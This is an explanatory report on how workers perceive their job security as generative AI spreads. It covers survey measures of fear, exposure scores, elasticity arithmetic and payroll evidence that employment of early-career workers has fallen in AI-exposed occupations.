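# Job security under AI adoption: why some workers feel protected and others expect to be displaced

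## What do job security and exposure to AI mean?

Job security is a worker's prospect of keeping their job. It has always depended on the health of the employer and the wider economy. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have come to believe it also depends on generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) estimates that somewhat more than a third of American workers used these tools on the job at the end of 2025. Colleagues who use the same tools can have opposite expectations. Some expect to keep their jobs because few people have their skill, the law requires a human, the work takes thought, or they keep learning. Others expect AI to replace them.

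Perceived job security is a worker's own judgement of how likely they are to keep their job; its opposite is perceived job insecurity. A worker can feel safe a month before losing their job, or spend years dreading a dismissal that never comes. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the chance of getting one, because AI does work that people did. Much of the public argument about AI and work is also about AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Exposure describes what AI can do, but people can easily mistake it for a forecast of displacement.

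### Measuring how secure people feel

Economists have often looked for objective signs of job insecurity, such as a temporary contract or an impending layoff, while psychologists have mostly treated it as a perception. Görgens-Ekermans, Ghezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement invariance of cognitive and affective job insecurity*, define it as a person's sense that the future of their job is unstable or at risk, whether or not it is. They separate a person's estimate of the likelihood of losing the job (cognitive job insecurity) from worry about losing it (affective job insecurity). A single parent with a mortgage may put the chance of dismissal at one in fifty and lose sleep over it, while a colleague close to retirement may put it at one in three and not much mind. Strictly, perceived job security refers to the estimated likelihood, but much of the polling on AI measures worry.

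Researchers also distinguish losing a job from losing what a person values in it. A translator may keep her job and salary but now spend her days correcting machine drafts. If an interviewer asks whether she has lost her job to AI, she will truthfully say no, and the interviewer won't learn how much her work has changed.

The most direct way to measure the perceived likelihood of job loss is to ask workers for a number. Hartley and colleagues asked American workers for the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. Until March 2026, they asked only people who already used generative AI at work, so averages from the earlier rounds describe only those users.

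*Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, part of the US central bank, measures workers' worry about losing their jobs to AI. Its survey asked people to rate the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The paper counts a 4 or a 5 as concern, so people who chose 3 count as unconcerned. The survey covered household heads, which probably leaves out many young workers who live with their parents.

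The share of workers counted as worried about AI depends on where the line is drawn. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 10 percent of Americans with jobs were very concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, and another 20 percent were somewhat concerned. A headline could accurately report either 10 or 30 percent. Some surveys allow only a yes or a no, which can group a worker who sees a 5 percent risk with one who sees 40 percent, or separate two workers who see the same risk but disagree about how much risk deserves a yes.

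*Fears and realisations of employment insecurity* (Dickerson and Green, 2009) compares verbal and numerical answers about the risk of losing a job. For years, a German household survey had asked workers how probable it was that they would lose their job in the next two years, with four possible answers from "definitely" to "definitely not". In 1999 the organisers kept the question but replaced the answers with a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Dickerson and Green found that answers on the numerical scale predicted actual job losses somewhat better. Because the two scales covered different years, a change in the labour market might explain part of the difference, so they also compared only the years on either side of the switch. Some psychologists have doubted that people can give reliable probabilities, and at least one experiment found that words conveyed risk as well as numbers did.

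German and Australian employees estimated their risk of losing their jobs at about twice the actual rate. But those who gave higher estimates did lose their jobs more often, so the answers are useful for telling who is at greater risk, and much less useful for predicting how many jobs will be lost.

### Whose job, and by when

People answer very differently when asked about AI's effect on their own job, their industry and the country. In the Boston Fed's December 2025 survey, about 10 percent of respondents were concerned about losing their own job to AI, while 60 percent expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry. A Quinnipiac poll found that 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, and 30 percent of workers had some concern about their own jobs.

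Tamilla Triantoro, an academic who worked on the Quinnipiac poll, thought that people more readily predict a tougher job market than imagine it hurting them. That may be so, but the difference between the two expectations doesn't prove it, because both can be accurate. If an industry of 1,000 people is going to cut 50 jobs, all 1,000 are right to expect layoffs, and 950 are right to expect to keep their own jobs. To show that people underestimate their own risk, a researcher has to compare the risk they report for themselves with the job losses that follow.

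The surveys also cover different time frames. Hartley and colleagues asked about two years. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked in June 2026 about jobs across the country over the next 20 years. The Boston Fed's statement gives no time frame, so one respondent may be thinking of next spring and another of the rest of their career.

Estimates of expected job loss are easy to misread when they cover different periods. Hartley and colleagues compared their average answer, a 20 percent chance of losing a job to AI within two years, with estimates of 16 to 18 percent for losing a job for any reason within one year, and concluded that the two fears are of similar size. But if the risk is the same in both years, 20 percent over two years is only about 11 percent a year. AI would then account for a large share of the job loss people expect, but not nearly all of it.

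### A present job and a future career

These questions assume that the person has a job, but students without one may also fear AI. In *When AI threatens future careers*, Zhang, Long and Chen (2026) distinguish this fear from job insecurity and define it as the perception that AI may shrink a person's future opportunities, replace jobs in their intended field, or lower the value of what they have learned. In an experiment with 205 Chinese university students, reading about a high threat from AI made students more likely to see the situation as a challenge and also more likely to see it as an obstacle. In a second survey, students who saw a challenge tended to report that they intended to find another career goal, while those who saw an obstacle tended to report that they intended to give up their current one. The researchers did not follow the students into work.

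Employed workers can feel secure in their current job and still doubt that they could find another as good. Dickerson and Green separate these two judgements, and the German survey had a question for each. A payroll clerk may think her employer will keep her until she retires and also think that no one will hire a payroll clerk again. Yang (2026), in *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, studies how people judge the risk to their occupation, combining how likely AI is to replace it with how bad the consequences would be. Yang found that people who rated this risk higher also felt less secure in their jobs, so the two perceptions are linked but distinct.

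The distinction corresponds to the two ways employment falls. Separations, meaning departures and dismissals, threaten people who have jobs, while hiring cuts threaten people who want them. If a law firm stops taking on trainees but dismisses no one, its staff will report feeling secure in a survey, and they will be right to. The people displaced will be outside the firm, most of them early-career workers aged about 22 to 25, and a survey that asks about "your job" won't include them.

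### Tasks, substitution and complementing

A job is a bundle of tasks. The standard inventory of tasks is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. One entry for acute care nurses includes setting up and monitoring ventilators and catheters, and one for online merchants includes sending e-mails to confirm a sale. Economists moved from studying jobs to studying tasks because a technology can transform one task without affecting another.

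AI substitutes for a worker when it does a task in the worker's place, and complements the worker when it makes them more productive at it. Economists drew this distinction for computers long before language models. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) summarises the account of David Autor and co-authors, in which computers substituted for people in routine tasks and complemented them in non-routine work that called for thought or dealing with other people.

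A civil engineer who has AI draft her cover letters gets back to engineering sooner, but the same ability threatens someone who is paid to draft letters. Hartley and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who used AI at work. Those who feared displacement less used it more for writing, while those who feared it more used it more for programming, mathematics and technology design. The researchers infer that people grow afraid when they watch AI do a core task of their occupation. That is plausible, but the researchers did not assign anyone to a task, and programmers may have had other reasons to worry.

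When AI replaces a person's work on one task, it can make them more productive in the job as a whole. The Boston Fed's economists therefore asked about tasks, specifically whether people relied on AI's suggestions more than on their own thinking, and whether they left easier work to AI and concentrated on harder work. Respondents who felt the largest productivity gains also tended to hand more work to AI. An accountant who no longer types up invoices may have more time for clients, but whether her job becomes more or less secure depends on how her employer uses that time.

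### The exposure score

The most widely used measure of exposure comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper that the journal *Science* published in revised form in 2024. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. For each task they asked whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality, where equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Human annotators and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, each sorted the tasks under three labels:

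- E0: a language model brings no such saving, or makes the result worse.
- E1: a language model alone can halve the time.
- E2: a language model can halve the time only with added software, such as a program that connects it to a company's records.

An occupation's score is the share of its tasks labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2. The two jobs below are invented, and each has ten equally weighted tasks.

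| Invented job | E1 tasks | E2 tasks | E0 tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Waiter | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 |

The analyst's E1 tasks might be summarising a long report, writing spreadsheet formulas and turning notes into slides. The E2 tasks need access to the firm's databases, and the E0 tasks are ones such as interviewing a wary manager. AI can help the waiter word the menu and, with the right software, take telephone bookings. The waiter's other eight tasks involve plates, tables and guests. Real scores vary even more. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), which uses the same scale, the average score is 0.069 for construction and extraction occupations and 0.741 for computer and mathematical ones.

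A score of 0.5 does not mean that AI can do half the job. Suppose the invented analyst works 40 hours a week and spends four hours on each task. Halving the time for the three E1 tasks saves six hours, or 15 percent of the week. If someone builds the software for the four E2 tasks, the total saving rises to 14 hours, or 35 percent. Another analyst with ten E2 tasks and no E1 tasks would also score 0.5, but would save nothing until someone built the software.

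The result depends heavily on the half weight given to E2 tasks. The invented analyst scores 0.3 with a weight of zero and 0.7 with a weight of one. In the *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs*, about 1.8 percent of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces, and the share rises to just over 46 percent when current and likely future software is included. Mouchel and colleagues rebuilt the measure in 2026 with seven newer models and argue that no data can settle the weight, because it expresses how much credit to give to software that does not yet exist. The version they adjusted to match actual use of AI counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores did at a weight of one half, but more when they counted only E1 tasks.

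The labels also depend on the labeller. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which Yin and colleagues gave the original instructions to three later models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about occupations that mix mental and physical work, where much of the skill is hard to write down as a list. Eloundou and colleagues had warned that their own analysis would largely fail if lists of tasks did not represent how people actually work.

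Eloundou and colleagues also reported that human annotators and GPT-4 struggled with tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgement. The score measures technical capability, so it doesn't account for a law that reserves a task for doctors. They define exposure without regard to whether AI would help workers or displace them, so an economist who finds that an occupation scores 0.7 knows to look for change there but doesn't yet know its direction.

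### Why saved time need not mean lost jobs

Suppose AI removes a share s of the labour a firm needs to produce each report it sells. If labour is the firm's only cost, wages stay the same, and price stays proportional to cost, then labour per report, cost per report and price all fall to (1 − s) times their old level.

Customers buy more when the price drops. How much more is the demand response, e, which economists call the price elasticity of demand: roughly, the percentage rise in sales for each one percent cut in price. If e stays constant, sales rise to (1 − s)^(−e) times their old level. Employment is labour per report multiplied by the number of reports, so it becomes

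(1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

times its old level.

If a firm has 100 analysts and s = 0.2, which is within the 15 to 35 percent range of the invented example, the price falls by 20 percent. With a demand response (e) of 0.5, customers buy about 12 percent more reports. Each report needs a fifth less labour, so the firm needs 89 analysts, about 11 percent fewer. With a demand response of 1.5, customers buy about 40 percent more reports and the firm needs 112 analysts, about 12 percent more. With a demand response of 1, the two effects cancel and employment stays at 100. In this simple case, whether employment rises or falls depends only on whether e is above or below 1. The share of labour saved affects the size of the change.

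Exposure to AI alone is a poor basis for predicting job loss. Employment in two occupations with the same exposure score can move in opposite directions if lower prices lead customers to buy much more of one service but no more of the other. Cheaper tax preparation probably does not lead people to file many more returns, but companies may commission much more software if its price falls.

The simple case leaves out several factors, some of them large enough to reverse the answer. Labour is rarely the only cost. If it is half the cost of a report and the other costs do not change, a 20 percent saving in labour lowers the price by only 10 percent. With a demand response of 1.5, sales then rise by about 17 percent, and employment falls by about 6 percent instead of rising by 12 percent as in the simple case. The demand response would have to exceed about 2.1 to keep all 100 analysts employed.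 The AI itself also costs money, which keeps the price higher still. And a firm with weak competitors may keep its old price and take the saving as profit. It then sells no more reports and needs 20 percent fewer analysts.

The formula also fails when AI removes nearly all the labour. With a demand response of 1.5, it implies that a firm that cuts the labour in each report by 99 percent will end up with ten times as many analysts. Demand can't keep growing like that, because customers run out of uses for reports. And a firm that removes all the labour needs no analysts, however many reports it sells. A demand response that protects an occupation when AI saves a fifth of the work may therefore not protect it when AI saves nine tenths.

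The calculation also holds fixed wages, the quality of the reports, the new tasks that firms invent for people, and the income of customers, some of whom may be losing work to AI themselves. It ignores timing too. A firm can cut staff within weeks of a new tool's arrival, while customers may take years to find new uses for a cheaper service, so employment could fall first and recover later. Finally, the calculation gives the number of positions but not who fills them. The 112 analysts at the end may not include all of the original 100, and an analyst whose tasks AI took over may have been right to feel insecure even though the occupation was growing.

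## How many workers expect AI to cost them their jobs, and which ones?

The most direct estimate comes from Hartley and colleagues, who asked U.S. workers for the probability of losing their jobs to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent, with 25 percent among people who used generative AI at work and 18 percent among those who did not. They surveyed 25,146 people in six quarterly rounds between December 2024 and March 2026, recruiting them through the survey-panel company Dynata and weighting the answers to match the workforce by age, sex, education and race.

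Far fewer than 25,146 people gave these answers. The first round did not include the question, and only about 7,500 respondents across the six rounds used generative AI at work. Non-users were not asked until March 2026, so their 18 percent figure comes from a single round, and the average for all workers depends on it. The survey therefore can't show whether non-users grew more afraid during 2025. The interview also ended early for anyone who had never heard of generative AI, and those people would probably have given low numbers.

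The 20 percent average measures how likely workers think displacement is, not how many expect it. Among people who used AI at work, 10 percent put their risk above 50 percent, meaning they thought it more likely than not that AI would take their job within two years, while 40 percent put it below 5 percent. Among non-users, 53 percent put their risk below 5 percent, so the other 47 percent must have averaged between 33 and 38 percent for the group's average to reach 18 percent. Some people who answered 50 may have meant only that they didn't know, which would raise the average without reflecting much fear.

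### Why polls give such different figures

Polls put the share of Americans who fear or expect job losses from AI at anywhere from 10 to 71 percent, and much of the difference depends on whose job the question is about. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 71 percent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs nationwide over the next 20 years. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, which Konduparty reported in June for the news site The American Bazaar, 53 percent worried that AI could put them or another member of their household out of work.

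Asking whether anyone in a household worries about losing their job to AI produces a higher figure than asking workers only about their own jobs, even if workers are no more worried. Suppose 30 percent of workers worry about their own jobs and partners' worries are unrelated. Then at least one partner is worried in 51 percent of two-earner households. Couples probably share some of their worries, so the actual difference is smaller.

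Polls about a person's own job give lower figures, but their questions differ. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. In *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp), 18 percent thought that AI or automation would probably eliminate their job within five years. Both questions cover warehouse robots and self-service tills as well as chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025), about a third of workers expected AI to mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run, which need not mean losing their present job.

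The results also depend on the cut-off for counting someone as worried. The Boston Fed's 10 percent, from December 2025, includes only the two highest answers on a five-point scale. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, commissioned a YouGov poll of 51,993 Americans at almost the same time. It also used a five-point scale, but Anthropic (2026) counted every answer from 2 ("somewhat worried") upwards and found 64 percent worried about job loss. The cut-off explains only part of the 54-point difference, because the Boston economists asked about the respondent's own job, while the Anthropic poll listed job loss as one of 20 possible harms from AI.

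### Which workers expect displacement

Hartley and colleagues split workers into two halves by the exposure score of their occupation. The more exposed half put their risk of losing their job to AI at 21 percent on average. The less exposed half put it at 16 percent, even though by this measure AI can speed up relatively few of their tasks. Exposure therefore goes with fear of job loss, but not very strongly.

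The differences between individual occupations are larger. The researchers list average answers for occupations that use AI most for writing, programming or speaking. The table shows the occupations with at least 25 respondents.

| Occupation | Average expected risk, AI users | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientists | 37% | 25 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 28% | 26 |
| Home health and personal care aides | 27% | 33 |
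| Software developers and programmers | 26% | 228 |
| Real estate agents | 18% | 38 |
| Lawyers and judicial law clerks | 11% | 69 |

Most of these groups are too small to rank. Five very worried research scientists would shift their group's average a lot. The gap between software developers and lawyers is based on more people and is harder to dismiss, since language models are good at drafting both code and legal text. Licensing may be part of the reason, since lawyers need a licence and developers do not, but the two occupations differ in many other ways.

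Boston Fed economists questioned about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and again in December 2025, in a module added to a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Over that year, the share worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5 percent to just over 10 percent, with increases in nearly every industry, education level and age group. A broader measure, which also counted people who worried about lower wages and people who were thinking of other work and did not believe they could adapt to AI, rose from about 11 to 18 percent.

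The most worried respondents in 2025 worked in consumer services (23 percent), leisure services (21 percent) and firm services (15 percent). The least worried worked in education (2 percent) and in trade, manufacturing and transport (3 percent). Based on exposure scores, one would expect a different order, since much leisure work is physical or done in person, while teaching involves a lot of text. One possible explanation is that jobs in leisure and consumer services were already less secure, so workers there could more easily imagine losing them for any reason, including AI. Teachers, many of whom have stable public jobs, may have found this harder to imagine.

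Worry rose most among the most educated respondents. No one with a doctorate or a professional degree (such as law or medicine) was worried in 2024, but a year later 14 percent of doctorate holders and more than 11 percent of professional degree holders were. These figures probably come from very few people. About 2 percent of American adults hold a doctorate, so a sample with the same proportion would include about 26 of them, and 14 percent of 26 is three or four people. The panel also rotates, so most people in the second wave were not in the first.

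Even so, the direction of the Boston result is probably right. In Anthropic's much larger YouGov poll, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten percentage points more likely to worry about job loss than people with a high school education or less. That question was not about respondents' own jobs, so it supports the Boston result only indirectly.

Expectations also vary by age, and they have changed fastest among the youngest adults. In 2024, 61 percent of Americans under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. McClain and Park found that this share had risen to 73 percent by June 2026, about the same as among people aged 30 to 64. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose only from 58 to 63 percent.

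### How the pattern has changed since 2022

In Pew's first survey on this question, the workers most exposed to AI seemed the least worried about it. Pew Research Center's *Workers’ views on the risk of AI to their jobs* (2023) used a survey from December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, that asked working adults whether AI in the workplace would help or hurt them personally over the next 20 years. Overall, 19 percent expected more help than hurt, 17 percent more hurt than help, and 34 percent equal amounts, while 31 percent were not sure.

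In information and technology, 32 percent of workers expected AI to help more than hurt, and 11 percent expected the reverse. In professional, scientific and technical services, where Pew classed about half of workers as highly exposed to AI, 26 percent expected it to help more. In hospitality, services and the arts, 14 percent did, and four in ten were unsure.

Gallup's August 2023 poll found that American workers with and without a college degree were about equally worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete. Until then, workers without a degree had been much more worried. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the share of college-educated workers with this fear rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2023, accounting for most of the increase among all workers. Among workers aged 18 to 34, the share rose from 17 percent to almost 30 percent.

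Three years later, the survey by Hartley and colleagues found that exposed workers were more fearful than less exposed ones. This may be a reversal, but the two surveys asked different questions. Pew asked whether AI would help or hurt, and a programmer can believe that AI will help her in most years of her career and also that she has a one in four chance of losing this job to it. Pew also compared industries, while Hartley and colleagues compared occupations. An accountant at a hotel chain would count as less exposed by industry but highly exposed by occupation.

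The older pattern across industries has partly survived. Workers in hospitality, services and the arts were among the least hopeful about AI in 2022, and workers in leisure services were among the most worried in the Boston data for 2025. The change is clearer among educated workers and people in exposed occupations, who used to fear technology less than others did and now fear it as much or more.

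Headlines about rapid progress in AI could be one cause. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a similar idea on 2,440 American adults, in an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. They showed people forecasts in which AI capable of transforming the economy would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses to occur. Reading one text in a survey is far less exposure than years of news, so the experiment cannot rule out a slow effect. Experience at work could be another cause. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis found in Gallup's data that frequent AI users also tend to fear more for their jobs.

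### What Anthropic's users reported

In December 2025, Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users using its own large-scale interview tool. *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports that one fifth of them voiced concern about economic displacement. Some were worried about themselves, and others about people in general. One of the latter, a software developer, thought companies might use AI to replace junior staff.

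The interviewers did not ask everyone directly whether they expected to lose their job. The researchers used Claude to infer each person's occupation and career stage from the answers, and to identify those who indicated that AI was already replacing their role or soon would. They then compared this with each occupation's "observed exposure", the share of its tasks for which people already use Claude. Observed exposure measures what people do with one company's AI, while the older exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues estimates what AI could do.

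For every ten-point increase in observed exposure to AI, the share of people who saw a threat to their own job rose by 1.3 points. Software engineers worried more than elementary school teachers, and the most exposed quarter of respondents mentioned the threat three times as often as the least exposed quarter. Early-career respondents mentioned it much more often than senior ones, but the researchers could infer career stage for only about half the sample, sometimes from details such as a mention of homework.

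The one-fifth figure cannot be generalized to all workers. Everyone in the sample had a personal Claude account and chose to answer, so the interviews missed people who avoid AI and those who use it only through an employer's account. The figure also counts only worries that people brought up, so someone who feared losing her job but didn't mention it would count as unworried.

Comparisons within the sample are more useful because many of these biases affect all the groups being compared, though not equally. A programmer talking about using AI at work may be more likely to bring up replacement than a teacher using Claude to plan a holiday, so some of the link between exposure and worry may reflect what came up in conversation. Having 80,000 interviews instead of 800 does not reduce this bias. But Hartley and colleagues asked a separate sample directly and found a link in the same direction,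 which makes it more believable than either result would alone.

### Fear for oneself and fear for others

Anthropic followed the interviews with a survey that asked its users direct questions, starting in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) matched about 9,700 users' answers to records of how they used Claude. Ten percent of these users thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year. Of those, 38 percent, or about 4 percent of the whole sample, named AI when asked to explain their forecast. On average, respondents were more worried about others than about themselves. Over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year.

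These respondents are not typical of American workers. About 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American employees, and only 12 percent were women. Still, the survey is more informative about self-assessment than most polls because it asked about a peer, a junior colleague and a senior colleague as well as the respondent. If everyone in an office accurately rated their own risk and that of a typical peer, the two averages should match. When people rate their peers' risk above their own, either they are too optimistic about themselves or they are safer than their peers. Frequent Claude users who answer surveys about work might be safer, but the survey can't show whether they are.

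Most other polls compare a person with a whole industry, and the two answers can differ and both be right. The same is true of comparisons with coworkers. In March 2026, Hartley and colleagues asked about the probability that at least one coworker would lose their job to generative AI. If everyone in a workplace has the same independent risk p, the chance that at least one of n coworkers loses a job is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 20 coworkers and a risk of 3 percent each, that is 46 percent, so a worker can consistently answer 3 percent for herself and 46 percent for her coworkers.

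In the Boston Fed's figures, 3 percent of respondents in trade, manufacturing and transport worried about their own jobs, while 65 percent expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer jobs to their industry. In education, the figures were 2 and 30 percent. The much larger gap in trade, manufacturing and transport could mean that people there are complacent, or only that some layoffs are almost certain in industries of that size.

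Many workers who expected layoffs may also have expected AI to create jobs. Over half of respondents in firm services and leisure services thought it would create new positions, as did 37 percent in consumer services. Someone who expects her employer to cut one team and expand another can reasonably predict layoffs and still feel secure, especially if she thinks she could move to the growing team.

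### Workers outside the United States

Fewer surveys outside the United States ask people about AI and their own jobs. YouGov polled more than 4,500 adults in the United States, Britain, India and Brazil for Udemy, a company that sells online courses. Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves* reports that 39 percent in Britain were worried about AI's effect on their own occupation and 70 percent about its effect on the economy. The American figures were 47 and 72 percent.

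The 47 percent is well above the 27 and 30 percent that Gallup and Quinnipiac found for Americans' own jobs in 2026, probably because worry about effects on one's occupation covers more than losing a job. That makes the figure hard to use as a measure of expected job loss. Comparing countries within the poll is safer. The British were about as worried as Americans about the economy but noticeably less worried about themselves. Udemy has a commercial interest in finding that workers see the danger but put off learning new skills, though it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difference between the two countries.

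Anthropic's second survey found that Claude users in lower-income countries worried more about job loss, for themselves and for colleagues, than those in high-income countries. They also thought AI could do a larger share of their work, by about ten percentage points. Measures based on occupations suggest the opposite, because rich countries have more office jobs. The researchers' explanation is that AI may take over a larger part of what people in poorer countries do from day to day, whatever their job title. Claude users are probably a small and unusual part of the workforce in poorer countries, so the result is little more than a reason to survey those countries properly.

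The best regular data for the euro area concern job loss from any cause. The European Central Bank surveyed about 19,000 adults in 11 countries in April 2026. Employed people put their chance of losing their job within three months at 8.8 percent, up from 8.2 percent in January (The Brussels Times, *Rising inflation perceptions clash with falling long-term expectations in euro area*). The survey did not ask why, so the rise may be unrelated to AI.

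If every European worker faced an 8.8 percent risk of losing their job each quarter, about 31 percent would lose their jobs within a year, far more than in an ordinary year. People probably answer such questions with a general sense of risk and adjust too little for the length of the period. Similarly, American workers who gave a 20 percent chance over two years might have given a similar figure if Hartley and colleagues had asked about one year or five.

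## Has employment fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI?

Workers in exposed occupations fear for their jobs somewhat more than other workers do. Comparing employment in those occupations before and after ChatGPT's release can't show whether that fear is justified, because interest rates also rose sharply and the pandemic ended during those years. Economists therefore compare occupations with one another, usually by difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in a less affected group from the change in a more affected one.

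### How the comparison works

Suppose a town has 2,000 bookkeepers, who are highly exposed to AI, and 1,000 electricians, who are not.

| Invented town | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 2,000 | 1,900 | −5% |
| Electricians | 1,000 | 1,060 | +6% |

The town has lost 100 bookkeepers. If bookkeeping had grown as fast as electrical work, the town would now have 2,120 bookkeepers, so the shortfall is 220, or about 10 percent. Economists also express this shortfall as the gap between the two growth rates, here 11 percentage points.

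The shortfall measures the effect of AI only if the two occupations would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the two grew at similar rates in earlier years. If bookkeeping had already been growing one point a year more slowly than electrical work since 2018, about four of the eleven points would have appeared without AI.

AI can also affect employment in the comparison group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that Goldman Sachs compared 208,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. If some of those construction jobs went to the town's electricians, AI would have widened the gap between the two occupations without any bookkeeper losing a job. If AI harmed both groups equally, subtracting one group's change from the other's would not reveal the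 harm.

### Early-career workers in American payrolls

The study economists argue about most is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorts occupations into fifths by the exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues.

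Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, it grew by about 4 percent. The researchers found no sign of economy-wide displacement.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Early-career employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Nearly half of the current gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so fewer early-career jobs disappeared from exposed occupations than the 19 percent figure suggests.

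Experienced workers show no comparable gap. This is evidence that a slump in demand for what the occupation produces did not cause the gap, because a slump should hurt experienced workers too.

The researchers trace the gap to hiring rather than separations. Since 2022, both have fallen at all ages, in what economists call a "low hire, low fire" labour market. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones, whereas a wave of dismissals would have pushed them up. Hiring fell further in the highly exposed occupations.

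A general hiring freeze might produce the same pattern without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers first enter at 22 or later, and a freeze affects new entrants most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap is similar in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, though the sample for that age group is small and its numbers fluctuate.

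The low rate of dismissals may not last. Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If that holds for AI, employees whose jobs look safe today may lose them in the next recession.

The way people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes an index that sorts conversations with Claude by occupation and by whether the user hands a task over (automation) or works on it with the model. Occupations with automated use one standard deviation above average had about 10 percent less employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds. The difference was about 4 percent for those aged 26 to 30 and shrank further with age. Collaborative use was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. The index covers only one company's users and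 relies on Claude to label the conversations, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI were substituting for beginners and complementing more experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and complements knowledge gained through practice. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the share of workers in each occupation who had a degree.

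### How much of the gap is due to AI?

The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused all of the gap or any particular share of it. Education is the biggest difficulty in attributing the gap to AI. Early-career employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference shrinks to 9 points. In a second sample, covering firms present since 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment shrinks the difference from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

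It's hard to say which estimate is closer to the truth. If AI is good at exactly the things universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. The two explanations are hard to separate because exposure and education overlap so much. Graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

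Separating graduate and non-graduate occupations helps a little. Where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, employment fell by fairly similar amounts in more and less exposed occupations, so exposure explains less there. Where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. Bad schooling during the pandemic does not explain that pattern well.

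Trends from before ChatGPT also make the decline harder to interpret. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, when much office work moved online. Early-career employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The researchers attribute roughly 13 of those 30 points to the boom unwinding. They note that relative employment was back at its old level by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years, which counts against a simple return to normal but doesn't rule out a slower change that began before ChatGPT and continued.

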